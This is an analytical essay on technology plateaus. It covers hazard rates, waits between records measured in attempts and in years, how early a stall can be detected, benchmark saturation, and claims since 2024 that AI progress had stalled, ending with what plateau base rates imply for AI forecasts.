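If the hazard rate is 3.7% a year for every plateau, a breakthrough in the next year is as likely for a plateau that has lasted forty years as for one that began last year. Many people would disagree, some because they think a technology that has not improved for decades has probably reached its limit, and others because they think decades of work must be about to produce a breakthrough. Years may also be the wrong unit, since a field of ten thousand researchers tries more ideas in a year than a field of ten. In the largest body of evidence, which is measured in attempts instead, a long run of failures is associated with a long remaining wait. When plateaus are measured in years, the effect is much harder to find, and it should nearly disappear where the number of attempts grows fast.

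### Constant, falling and rising rates

To compare the possibilities, suppose the median plateau lasts 20 years in each case, about the same as in the AI Impacts collection. If the hazard rate is constant, it is about 3.5% a year, and a plateau that has lasted ten years is as likely to end in the next year as a new one.

The yearly rate at which plateaus end would fall with age if researchers tried the most promising ideas first, so that each failure left less promising ones. It would also appear to fall if some plateaus were easier to end than others. Suppose that half of them have a 10% chance of ending each year and the other half a 1% chance. New plateaus then have an average rate of 5.5%, but the easy ones tend to end first, so the average is 3.5% after ten years and 2.2% after twenty, even though no technology has become harder to improve. A forecaster who can't tell the two kinds apart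 should still use a falling rate, such as 1/(20 + t), where t is the plateau's age in years.

The breakthrough rate would rise during a plateau if progress accumulated out of sight. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) describes a buyer who replaces a product only after several small improvements have added up. The improvements arrive at random, but the longer the buyer has waited, the more likely the next one is to be enough. A plateau might work the same way if engineers had to overcome two obstacles in turn before a breakthrough. If they overcome obstacles at a constant rate λ, the share of plateaus that last longer than t years is e^(−λt) · (1 + λt), and a median of 20 years requires λ = 0.084 per year.

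| Hazard rate | At 10 years | At 40 years | Median remaining wait at 10 years | Median remaining wait at 40 years | Chance that a ten-year-old plateau ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.5% | 3.5% | 20 years | 20 years | 16% |
| Falling | 3.3% | 1.7% | 30 years | 60 years | 14% |
| Rising | 3.8% | 6.5% | 14 years | 10 years | 19% |

The choice hardly matters for a five-year forecast about a ten-year-old plateau, but the median remaining wait for a forty-year-old plateau could be 10 years or 60, depending on that choice.

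The AI Impacts collection does not support a rate that falls this steeply. The falling rate implies that 31% of plateaus last more than 45 years, while the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 17%. The rising rate implies that 79% last more than ten years and 11% more than 45, which is closer to the estimates of 78% and 17%. A constant rate is also closer to the estimates than the falling rate. But the collection omits short plateaus, which makes young plateaus look less likely to end than they are. Bergal's mathematical conjectures also fit a constant rate.

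### Waits counted in attempts

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, collected far more data, covering 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine systems. For each task, they recorded which attempts beat the best result so far.

| System | What counts as one task | Tasks | Attempts | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | Critical temperature in one chemical family | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
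| Protein structures | Fit between model and data for one group of proteins | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| Artificial intelligence | One benchmark task | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Biomedical computing | One DREAM research contest | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Data science | One Kaggle competition | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| Data science | One TopCoder match | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| Hard optimisation problems | One programming contest | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
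| Formula 1 | Speed at one circuit | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Building a wheel | One chain of participants in an experiment | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

Yin and Wang measure waits between records, and any gain counts as a record, however small, so these are not necessarily waits between breakthroughs. They start counting at any attempt, whether or not it set a record. For the nth attempt at a task, Q is the number of attempts since the last record and W is the number remaining until the next, so the whole wait between the two records is Q + W. This method gives long waits extra weight, as does looking at stalled technologies on a random date.

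In all nine systems, the remaining waits have a heavy tail, so very long waits are much more common than they would be with a constant hazard rate. The chance of a wait of exactly w attempts falls roughly as w^(−γ), with γ between 2 and 3. If half of all waits exceed 100 attempts, about one in 1,000 would exceed 1,000 attempts with a constant rate, compared with between one in 20 and one in 200 with the heavy tail. Yin and Wang acknowledge that such power laws are hard to establish from data. The AI tasks and the wheel experiments average fewer than 30 attempts each, which is too few to learn much from about very long waits.

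Records also accumulate faster than they would by luck alone. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, the nth would have a 1/n chance of being the best so far, and a thousand attempts would produce about seven records. If each attempt had a fixed chance of setting a record, records would grow in proportion to attempts. All nine systems fall between these extremes.

The longer a task has gone without a record (Q), the longer the next one tends to take (W), while tasks with several recent records usually get another soon.

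### A model of the remaining wait

Yin and Wang explain these patterns with a model in which every solution has many components, each with its own score. Some attempts are radical and draw new random scores for every component. The rest are incremental and keep the best solution so far, redrawing one component's score until it improves and then moving to the next.

The remaining wait follows from a simple property of random draws. Suppose that Q draws have been made on one component and that w more follow. Each of the Q + w draws is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the best is among the first Q, and no record comes, is Q/(Q + w). The same reasoning applies to radical attempts, except that they compete with every earlier radical attempt and not only with those since the last record. Multiplying the two chances gives

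P(W ≥ w) ≈ 1/(1 + w/n) · 1/(1 + w/Q).

The proportion of radical attempts cancels out because it reduces the past and future numbers of attempts by the same factor. The part with Q matches Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule for Q attempts without a success. However, they assumed a constant rate, while here the search really gets harder.

If a task has had 1,000 attempts and the last record came 100 attempts ago, the chance of no record in the next 100 attempts is 1/1.1 × 1/2, or 45%. The median remaining wait is 84 attempts, but there is a 10% chance that it will exceed about 550.

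| Attempts since the last record, out of 1,000 | Chance that the next attempt sets a record | Median remaining wait in attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | 1.1% | 84 |
| 500 | 0.3% | 281 |

As a rule of thumb, the median remaining wait is somewhat shorter than the wait so far. This rule fails immediately after a record, when the wait so far is zero, and it doesn't predict the size of the next gain.

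In the model, a record makes another more likely because the search moves to a component that nobody has worked on much, which would explain the bursts. But tasks that differ in difficulty would produce the same correlation between Q and W even if each had a constant rate of its own, just as a mixture of easy and hard plateaus does. For a forecast about one task, it makes little difference which explanation is right. It matters more to a research manager, because switching to a fresh component restores the chance of success if the model is right, but not if the task was always hard.

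The data are also a limited guide to technology. Kaggle competitions supply 85% of the attempts, and an attempt there usually costs little compared with developing a new superconductor or chip process. The superconductor records cover each chemical family separately, so they leave out advances like the one in 1986, when researchers moved to a different family.

Yin and Wang tested one prediction about effort. In some of the programming contests, entrants could see each other's solutions from the start, while in later ones the organisers hid them for the first two days. Entrants set about 2.3 times as many records when solutions were visible as when they were hidden, over the same interval. In closed data-science competitions, the current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. A count of attempts therefore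 overstates the effort in a field where competitors keep their best methods secret, because most of them are not building on those methods.

### Waits counted in years

M'Hamdi and Jeong looked for similar patterns in calendar time. They used 1,739,040 product records from two distributors of electronic components to track measures such as the clock speed of memory chips. Their frontier is the level that the best 1% of a year's products reach, and it never falls. They count a gain of more than 26% over the previous year with enough data as an advance.

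M'Hamdi and Jeong chose 29 capabilities by hand and found that 49 of 63 episodes of advance, or 77.8%, lasted a single year. On average, the first year supplied 79.3% of the gain over three years. These figures fit a pattern of flat stretches and jumps, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. In a wider panel of 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong counted 270 advances in 2,449 capability-years, or 11% a year. If advances came independently at that rate, about 89% of episodes would last one year. The observed 77.8% is lower, which suggests some clustering if the two samples are comparable. They also note that a missing year can make a gradual gain look sudden, and that they did not compare their results with a model of smooth progress.

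The 11% yearly chance of a 26% gain implies an average wait of about nine years. That is twice the typical wait for any improvement in Sood and colleagues' data, and less than half the length of the plateaus Heninger could see on a graph. This fits the rule that larger improvements take longer to arrive.

M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether a longer wait lowers the chance of an advance by regressing advances on the number of years since the last one. Each extra year cut the odds by about 9%, so after ten years the odds would be less than 40% of what they were right after an advance. They then shuffled the dates of each capability's advances 2,000 times to see how often chance would produce a drop that steep. The resulting p-value of 0.048 is weak evidence, because they ran four tests and had set a significance threshold of 0.0125.

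The effect vanished when they shuffled dates only within eight-year blocks (p = 0.716), which allows for slow changes in the overall rate. If a kind of component advanced often in the early 2000s and rarely afterwards, most of its long waits would fall in the later period, and the rate would seem to depend on the plateau's age when it really depended on the date. The second test isn't decisive either, because it keeps the number of advances in each block fixed and so would also hide a real effect of age that took more than eight years to show.

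The sample is small for questions about long plateaus. It contains 109 complete intervals between advances, and only 21 capabilities have two or more intervals. Like Sood and colleagues, M'Hamdi and Jeong leave out waits that were unfinished when their data stopped. They say their analysis neither reproduces nor refutes Yin and Wang's relation, because they measured complete waits, not the remaining wait from an arbitrary attempt.

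M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to forecast advances from the state of the market. Their basic model used four facts about the frontier's own history, including the time since the last advance. A larger model added twenty indicators, such as the number of leading manufacturers, the growth in product numbers and the progress of the runner-up. They trained both models on earlier years and tested them on each year from 2005 to 2023. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen case with an advance above one without. Adding the indicators lowered the score by 0.042 on average, and in 15 of the 19 years. The larger model gave 122 cases a 20% to 30% chance of an advance, but only 10.7% of them had one.

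A model with 24 variables fitted to 262 advances can easily pick up patterns that don't last. The data also contain no prices, sales or research spending, so the failure doesn't show that markets have no influence on waits. But it is a reason to be cautious about explanations fitted after the fact, such as the link between competition and longer waits in the Step And Wait model, because a factor can be associated with past waits without helping to predict when the next advance will come.

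### From attempts to years

The two studies would be easier to reconcile if research effort had grown quickly. Suppose researchers made 1,000 attempts last year and the number doubles every year. At last year's pace, 10,000 more attempts would have taken ten years, and 100,000 would have taken a century. With the doubling, they take about two and a half years and between five and six years. Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts needed adds only a little over three years.

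Growth in effort also changes what a plateau's age means. We can apply Yin and Wang's relation to a technology that improved for ten years before its plateau began.

| Attempts per year | Median remaining wait after a plateau of 10 years | After a plateau of 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.6 years | 18 years |
| Double every 13 years | 3.6 years | 6.0 years |
| Double every year | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |

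If research effort stays constant, an older plateau has a much longer remaining wait than a younger one. If effort doubles every year, age makes no difference. Each year then brings about as many attempts as all earlier years together, so the chance of a breakthrough per year stays constant even though the chance per attempt falls with every failure. Slower growth in effort may partly explain why neither the conjectures nor the electronic components show a clear effect of age.

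The half-year in the table is the wait for a record of any size, not for a breakthrough, and the relation assumes that future attempts are as good as past ones. Each of the five AI plateaus in the 2000s and 2010s lasted several times longer than half a year. No number of attempts can raise a frontier that has reached a true limit. The conversion matters most for AI systems that do research, because they could increase the number of attempts faster than universities can train people.

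### More researchers for the same progress

Economists have good evidence that a unit of research effort produces less than it used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Doubling the transistor density of chips at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

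Other fields have also needed more researchers to keep progress going. According to Chicago Booth, the number of researchers had to grow almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans, and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat. Across 15,000 American companies, producing the same growth would take 15 times as many researchers as 30 years earlier. For the United States as a whole, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to a passage quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2018).

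Chip density has not plateaued. It has traditionally doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace took a growing research effort. With as many researchers as in the early 1970s, working at today's productivity, the next doubling would take about 36 years and a 10% gain about five. Many rules for identifying plateaus would count that as one, and it would have happened because research effort had stopped growing. These figures exaggerate the slowdown, because productivity would have fallen less if fewer researchers had been using up the ideas.

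How much falling productivity offsets a rise in research effort depends on why productivity falls. If it halves every 13 years regardless of how much research people do, effort that doubles every year would still grow by about 90% a year after adjusting for the decline. But if productivity falls because researchers use up the easier ideas, faster research will use them up faster. On that explanation, each doubling of chip density has taken roughly 12% to 15% more researchers than the one before. More effort would still help. Taken literally, these figures imply that density would double five or six times a year if effort doubled annually. No factory could keep up with that, and long before progress reached that rate, building and testing the chips would limit it more than a shortage of ideas.

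Research effort also has to address the obstacle causing the plateau. Processor clock speeds stalled in 2004 even though chip research as a whole was still expanding. A larger research budget can shorten the wait for progress on one metric without improving another.

### When researchers crowd into one approach

A growing field may also try fewer different things. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that each AI breakthrough draws so many researchers to the winning method that it uses up the variety of ideas the next one would come from. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. The history of neural networks supports their general point, since a minority of researchers kept the method alive through a long period of neglect.

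There is fairly good evidence that attention has narrowed. Lu and colleagues took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly papers were spread across them. The coefficient is 0 for perfect equality and approaches 1 for extreme concentration. It stayed flat until 2017, the year of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

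In their figures, 53.81% of the 918,862 moves between AI, systems research and theory ended in AI. This is less striking than it looks, because the share would still have been almost half if as many people had left AI as joined it and few had moved between the other two fields.

The claim that ideas run out faster after each breakthrough has the weakest support. Lu and colleagues count a noun as an idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that level. For each period between breakthroughs, they fit the number of active nouns to an S-curve that declines at the end. The number fell slightly below the fitted ceiling after Krizhevsky's network of 2012, and much further below it after the Transformer. But the equation has six adjustable parameters, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has at most six yearly values, so the curve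 could fit almost any series of that length. Researchers can also develop a new method without coining a noun. Lu and colleagues say that the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion about language models.

None of this measures how long the next breakthrough will take. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) adds that much industrial research is never published, and companies may be trying approaches that don't appear in the papers.

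In Yin and Wang's model, the balance between radical and incremental attempts makes almost no long-run difference when records of all sizes are counted together, as long as some attempts are incremental. But it could matter a lot for large improvements. Suppose that only a radical attempt can end a plateau, and that 100 of the 1,000 attempts so far were radical. The median remaining wait is then another 100 radical attempts, or 1,000 more attempts of either kind if the radical share stays the same. If researchers crowd into the dominant approach and that share drops from one in ten to one in twenty, the wait doubles to 2,000 attempts.

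That would lengthen the wait from 20 years to 40 at a steady 50 attempts a year, but by only about six months if attempts double every year. Narrowing therefore delays a breakthrough most in a field whose total effort has stopped growing. It is unknown whether the radical share in AI has fallen, because keyword concentration does not measure how many researchers are trying something fundamentally different.

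## Can a plateau be recognised while it is happening?

A hazard rate is useful only once we know that a plateau has begun. A record that has not moved since last year could be in an ordinary wait between two steps or at the start of a long standstill. The difference usually becomes clear only after the record has stood for several times the usual wait, and by then a short plateau may be over. The claims since 2024 that AI has stalled are a good test of whether people can recognise a plateau early, because later data now exist for most of them. So far, the best AI systems have kept improving after each claim, although some of the claims were partly right about which methods were reaching their limits.

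### How long a silence has to last

Suppose that steps arrive at random, once every three years on average. The chance of seeing none for t years is e^(−t/3), which falls to 5% only after nine years. In general, a gap between steps has to last three times the average wait to be that unlikely. For a typical technology in Sood and colleagues' data, with an average wait of 4.5 years, the gap would have to last more than 13 years, and for the incandescent lamp, 59 years.

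A change is easier to spot when steps come at regular intervals. If waits still average three years but follow the Step And Wait model's gamma distribution with K = 4, only 5% exceed 5.8 years.

Plateaus are uncommon, so a silence that had only a 5% chance of occurring at the old rate does not imply a 95% chance that a long plateau has begun. To estimate that chance, we use the earlier onset rate of 3.4% a year and hazard rate of 3.7%, and assume that no steps occur during a plateau. We then add up the chances that a plateau began at each possible moment since the last step and is still running, and compare the total with the chance of an ordinary silence of the same length.

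| Years since the last step | Chance of such a silence at the old rate | Chance that a long plateau has begun |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 15% |
| 5 | 19% | 30% |
| 7 | 10% | 48% |
| 9 | 5% | 66% |
| 12 | 2% | 84% |

With the lower onset rate of 1.5%, the chance after nine years is only 43%. An observer who announces a plateau after three quiet years will usually be wrong, even about a technology that sometimes stalls.

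### False alarms and delay

Statisticians call the general problem change-point detection. A standard method, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of disappointing results. Suppose that a technology's measured growth averages 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that we want to know whether it has dropped to zero. Halfway between the two is 5%, so each year we update the total C with that year's growth g (in percent):

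C_new = max(0, C_old + 5 − g).

The method keeps a running total of how far each year's growth falls short of 5%. A year of 1% growth adds 4 points, and a year of 12% growth subtracts 7. The total never drops below zero, so good years long ago cannot hide a recent slowdown. The method raises an alarm when the total passes a chosen limit.

A low limit detects a standstill sooner but is also triggered by more runs of bad luck. The table gives approximate averages for yearly readings that follow a bell curve.

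| Alarm limit | Years between false alarms | Years to detect a real standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 39 | 4.4 |
| 30 points | 119 | 6.4 |
| 40 points | 338 | 8.3 |

With the middle limit, the average delay in detecting a plateau is longer than three of the five AI plateaus of the 2000s and 2010s lasted. The lowest limit detects plateaus sooner, but applying it to 40 technologies would produce about one false alarm a year. At the onset rates above, between 0.6 and 1.4 real plateaus would begin among those technologies each year, so roughly half of the alarms would be false.

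More frequent readings help if the noise comes from measurement error, because the errors average out. They help much less if progress itself is uneven, because weekly readings of a technology that advances in yearly bursts mostly repeat the same information.

A break in a trend is easier to find in hindsight, because analysts can try every possible date for it and fit one line to the data before that date and another to the data after. But they need data on both sides of the break, and the more dates they try, the more likely they are to mistake noise for a break.

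### How economists date recessions

Economists face the same trade-off with far better data. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when each recession began and ended, using monthly figures on employment, income, production and sales. It waits until it is confident it will not have to revise a date. Since 1980, it has announced the start or end of each recession 4 to 21 months after it happened.

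| Recession began | Months until announced | Recession ended | Months until announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 12 |
| July 1981 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 |
| July 1990 | 9 | March 1991 | 21 |
| March 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 20 |
| December 2007 | 12 | June 2009 | 15 |
| February 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 15 |

The recessions of 1990 and 2020 had already ended when the committee announced that they had begun. On average, the committee took twice as long to announce endings as beginnings, partly because a weak recovery is hard to tell from a pause in the decline. Small gains make plateaus hard to date for a similar reason.

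The committee's shortest delay was four monthly readings. A technology measured once a year would take four years to produce that many, usually from a single series. The two tasks differ somewhat, because economists also try to name the exact month. An investor who only wanted to know whether the economy was shrinking in late 2008 did not need to wait for the committee's announcement.

### When the test is at fault

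Scores can also flatten because of the test, even while the model keeps improving. If a model's ability improves by the same amount every year, its scores on a fixed set of questions over nine years might be 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Progress appears to start slowly, speed up and then stall, although the underlying rate is constant. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, scores will level off near 90%, which looks even more like a plateau because there seems to be room for improvement.

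Tests that are too hard also hide progress. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, as R&D World reports. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with context-management software that OpenAI had designed, so the measured size of the jump depends on the set-up.

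Researchers usually replace a test once models do too well on it, but then they can't compare the new scores with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves no continuous set of scores for plotting a long-term trend. There are two main ways around the problem.

One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It assumes that a model's score on a test is

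score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty and α how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Because many models take overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can estimate all the Cs and Ds together and put every model on one scale. The units are arbitrary.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to a model's successes and failures and reports the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the time horizon.

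The time horizon has a ceiling too, because METR needs some tasks that the best model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, was at about six hours, so the interval allows for anything from no progress in two months to an elevenfold gain. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called even its enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated. The estimate for a stronger model is even less precise. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which covers tasks done without written reasoning, finds that Astra scores at least 98% on ten of its benchmarks. The resulting estimate is 7.2 hours, with a lower bound of 13 minutes and no upper bound.

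The limit on what METR could measure could easily have caused a false alarm. From April 2025 to February 2026, at least five models raised METR's record, or about one every two months. If records come at random at that rate, six months without one should be enough to suspect a plateau. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at "at least 16 hours" and said that it could not measure reliably beyond that. It published longer tasks only in late November, so for six months it could not reliably measure a higher record, even if models had improved. Even in normal times, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns, measurements may come well after a model's release or not at all.

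Comparing one model's old score with another's revised score can also suggest a jump or a stall that never happened. In August 2025 METR gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In January METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models with new tasks, and GPT-5's rose to about three and a half hours. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and Lee's April 2026 article gives GPT-5 three hours.

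Finally, a metric can rise or stall without much effect on anything people care about. By 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test, but according to Second Thoughts they were still useless for most tasks. A later stall on that test would have been no evidence of a plateau in AI generally, just as the stall in clock speed was little evidence of one in total computing throughput.

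### Claims of a stall since 2024

The table gives readings from both measures. The time horizons up to Opus 4.6 are Lee's figures, and the ECI values are Epoch's.

| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% success | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |
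| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

The first prominent claims of a stall came in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg followed with similar reports about several companies. The frontier did not go on to stall. Within nine months the time horizon had more than quadrupled. Epoch later estimated that the best ECI score had been growing about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, so the reports appeared seven months into a period of unusually fast progress.

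The reporters may still have been right about larger models. Much of the later improvement came from training models with reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* in October 2025 that recent gains had come largely without larger training runs. That year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. Gains from larger training runs had apparently slowed while reinforcement learning produced new ones, much as chip makers kept shrinking circuits without using a shorter wavelength of light.

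The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived the claim that AI progress had stalled. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, describes the launch as disappointing, with only marginal gains on benchmarks, and says that Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence that November. But METR's first figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) posted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*, already gave little support to the idea of a stall. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, which was 25% longer than the previous record, Grok 4's 1 hour 50 minutes, and 49% longer than the 1 hour 32 minutes of OpenAI's own o3.

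GPT-5 came out less than four months after o3. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time of the time horizon at about 210 days, which implies a gain of about 45% between the two releases. So GPT-5 was almost exactly on the long-run trend. It looked small partly because OpenAI had released other models since GPT-4, which split a large improvement into several steps. Many people had also expected more. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon plausible by then, and commenters on tdo's post compared GPT-5 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress keeps accelerating. The result was fair evidence against the fastest forecasts, but it did not show that progress had plateaued. Half a year later the time horizon was about four times as long.

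Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, was more careful when he told The Guardian after Gemini 3 that hitting a wall was a "clear possibility" but that a stall was the less likely outcome. Progress has not stalled since. The ECI frontier rose 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra, or about 16 a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a similar figure, 16.4 points a year since August 2025, from OpenAI's in-house version of the index. But about a year without a stall is weak evidence for or against Bengio's claim, because even if the chance of a stall were 20% a year, there would be an 80% chance of seeing none in a given year.

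The latest claim is too recent to judge. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a report that a panel of 12 experts published on 10 November 2026. The panel says that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the largest models costs too much. It expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Like the reports of 2024, this is mainly a claim about one method, scaling. If the panel is right and the alternatives work, progress at the frontier may never plateau.

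Two failed claims and one untested one are too few to show that claims of a stall will always be wrong, and they are only weak evidence about the next such claim. Both failed claims, though, were reactions to one kind of model or one launch, made while the frontier was still rising on broader measures.

### Data from inside the companies

The technology writer Ramez Naam has the strongest evidence that these measures exaggerate progress. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) expects AI to progress very rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology, and he does not claim that it has reached a plateau. But in September he saw no sign of acceleration and argued that AI was still doing only short pieces of real research. He also warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

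*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compares benchmark trends with what OpenAI and Google report about tasks inside their own companies. Naam converts ECI scores into METR time horizons at 80% success. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures must be about 12 and 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predict.

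There are good reasons to expect a gap in level. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that METR's original tasks could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents and rarely penalised mistakes. METR has since tried to correct for this. Its update of 20 November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, includes longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where they need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful.

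A constant gap would not hide a plateau, because a measure that is always 33 times too high still shows whether progress has stopped. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is therefore the important one, but OpenAI's data only partly support it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

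We can turn these four figures into rough time horizons by treating the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fitting a logistic curve, as METR does with its own tasks.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend of four months. At 80% success, it grew by less than a third in seven months, which agrees with Naam. One observer could therefore use the same data to report fast exponential growth and another to report something close to a plateau. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to.

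In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus argued that a 50% success rate does not measure reliable performance, and for many uses the higher standard is the relevant one. But real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as stated. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon can barely move even when the model improves a great deal. Impossible tasks are one of three objections that Naam lists from his critics. The others are that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert, and that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead of the other two companies.

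OpenAI also cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now hand over harder tasks, the figures understate progress. Success rates also range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so a change in the mix of tasks alone could move the average.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years. If so, a low success rate today would be poor evidence of a limit. The same could have been said of the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 when every model was below 1%.

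### An acceleration is hard to date too

METR's other report of November 2026 points the opposite way from Naam's. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Their main estimate, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR widens the range to between 1.3 and 3 times when it includes other sources of uncertainty.

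Even with access to internal data, METR announced this change 13 months after the date it gives for the change. Epoch's estimate of a faster trend since April 2024 used data up to December 2025, 20 months later. It takes about as long to confirm that a recession has ended, and there is no obvious reason a slowdown of the same size would be easier to confirm.

Outsiders can check only part of the result. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version on the grounds that it was proprietary. The estimate also depends on three internal models that the public has not seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that the only change was a single jump when Mythos appeared.

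A jump and a steeper slope look alike on a short series, but after a single jump, growth continues at the old rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. METR's steeper trend is about 29 points a year, so the old rate was about 15 and dprkay's version would give about 25. The two forecasts would move apart by only about four points a year. Two versions of what dprkay takes to be the same underlying model already differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, so it could take many months of new models to tell which description is right.

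## What do the base rates imply for AI forecasts?

If an AI capability seems to be only a few years away, the base rates for plateaus hardly change its median arrival date, but they add a real chance that it arrives decades later. A forecaster can work this out by using the onset rate to estimate how likely AI is to enter a plateau before it reaches the capability, and the hazard rate to estimate how long that plateau would last.

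### A worked example

If a capability needs four more years of progress at the present pace, and the onset rate is 4% a year (the unadjusted figure from the AI Impacts collection), the chance of four years without a plateau is 0.96⁴, or 85%. That leaves a 15% chance that a plateau comes first. With the adjusted onset rates of 1.5% to 3.4% a year, that chance would be 6% to 13%.

The capability therefore arrives on time in 85% of cases, and the median stays at four years. In practice, the four-year estimate would also be uncertain. If the forecaster's 80% range runs from two to eight years, the risk of a plateau still moves the median by only about four months.

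The late end of the forecast changes much more. If the median plateau lasts 20 years, there is a one in ten chance that the capability takes more than 17 years to arrive. If the median is about six years, as it was for the five AI plateaus of the 2000s and 2010s, the 17 years falls to eight. Both figures assume that the hazard rate is constant and that progress resumes at its old pace after a plateau. The table repeats the calculation for higher onset rates.

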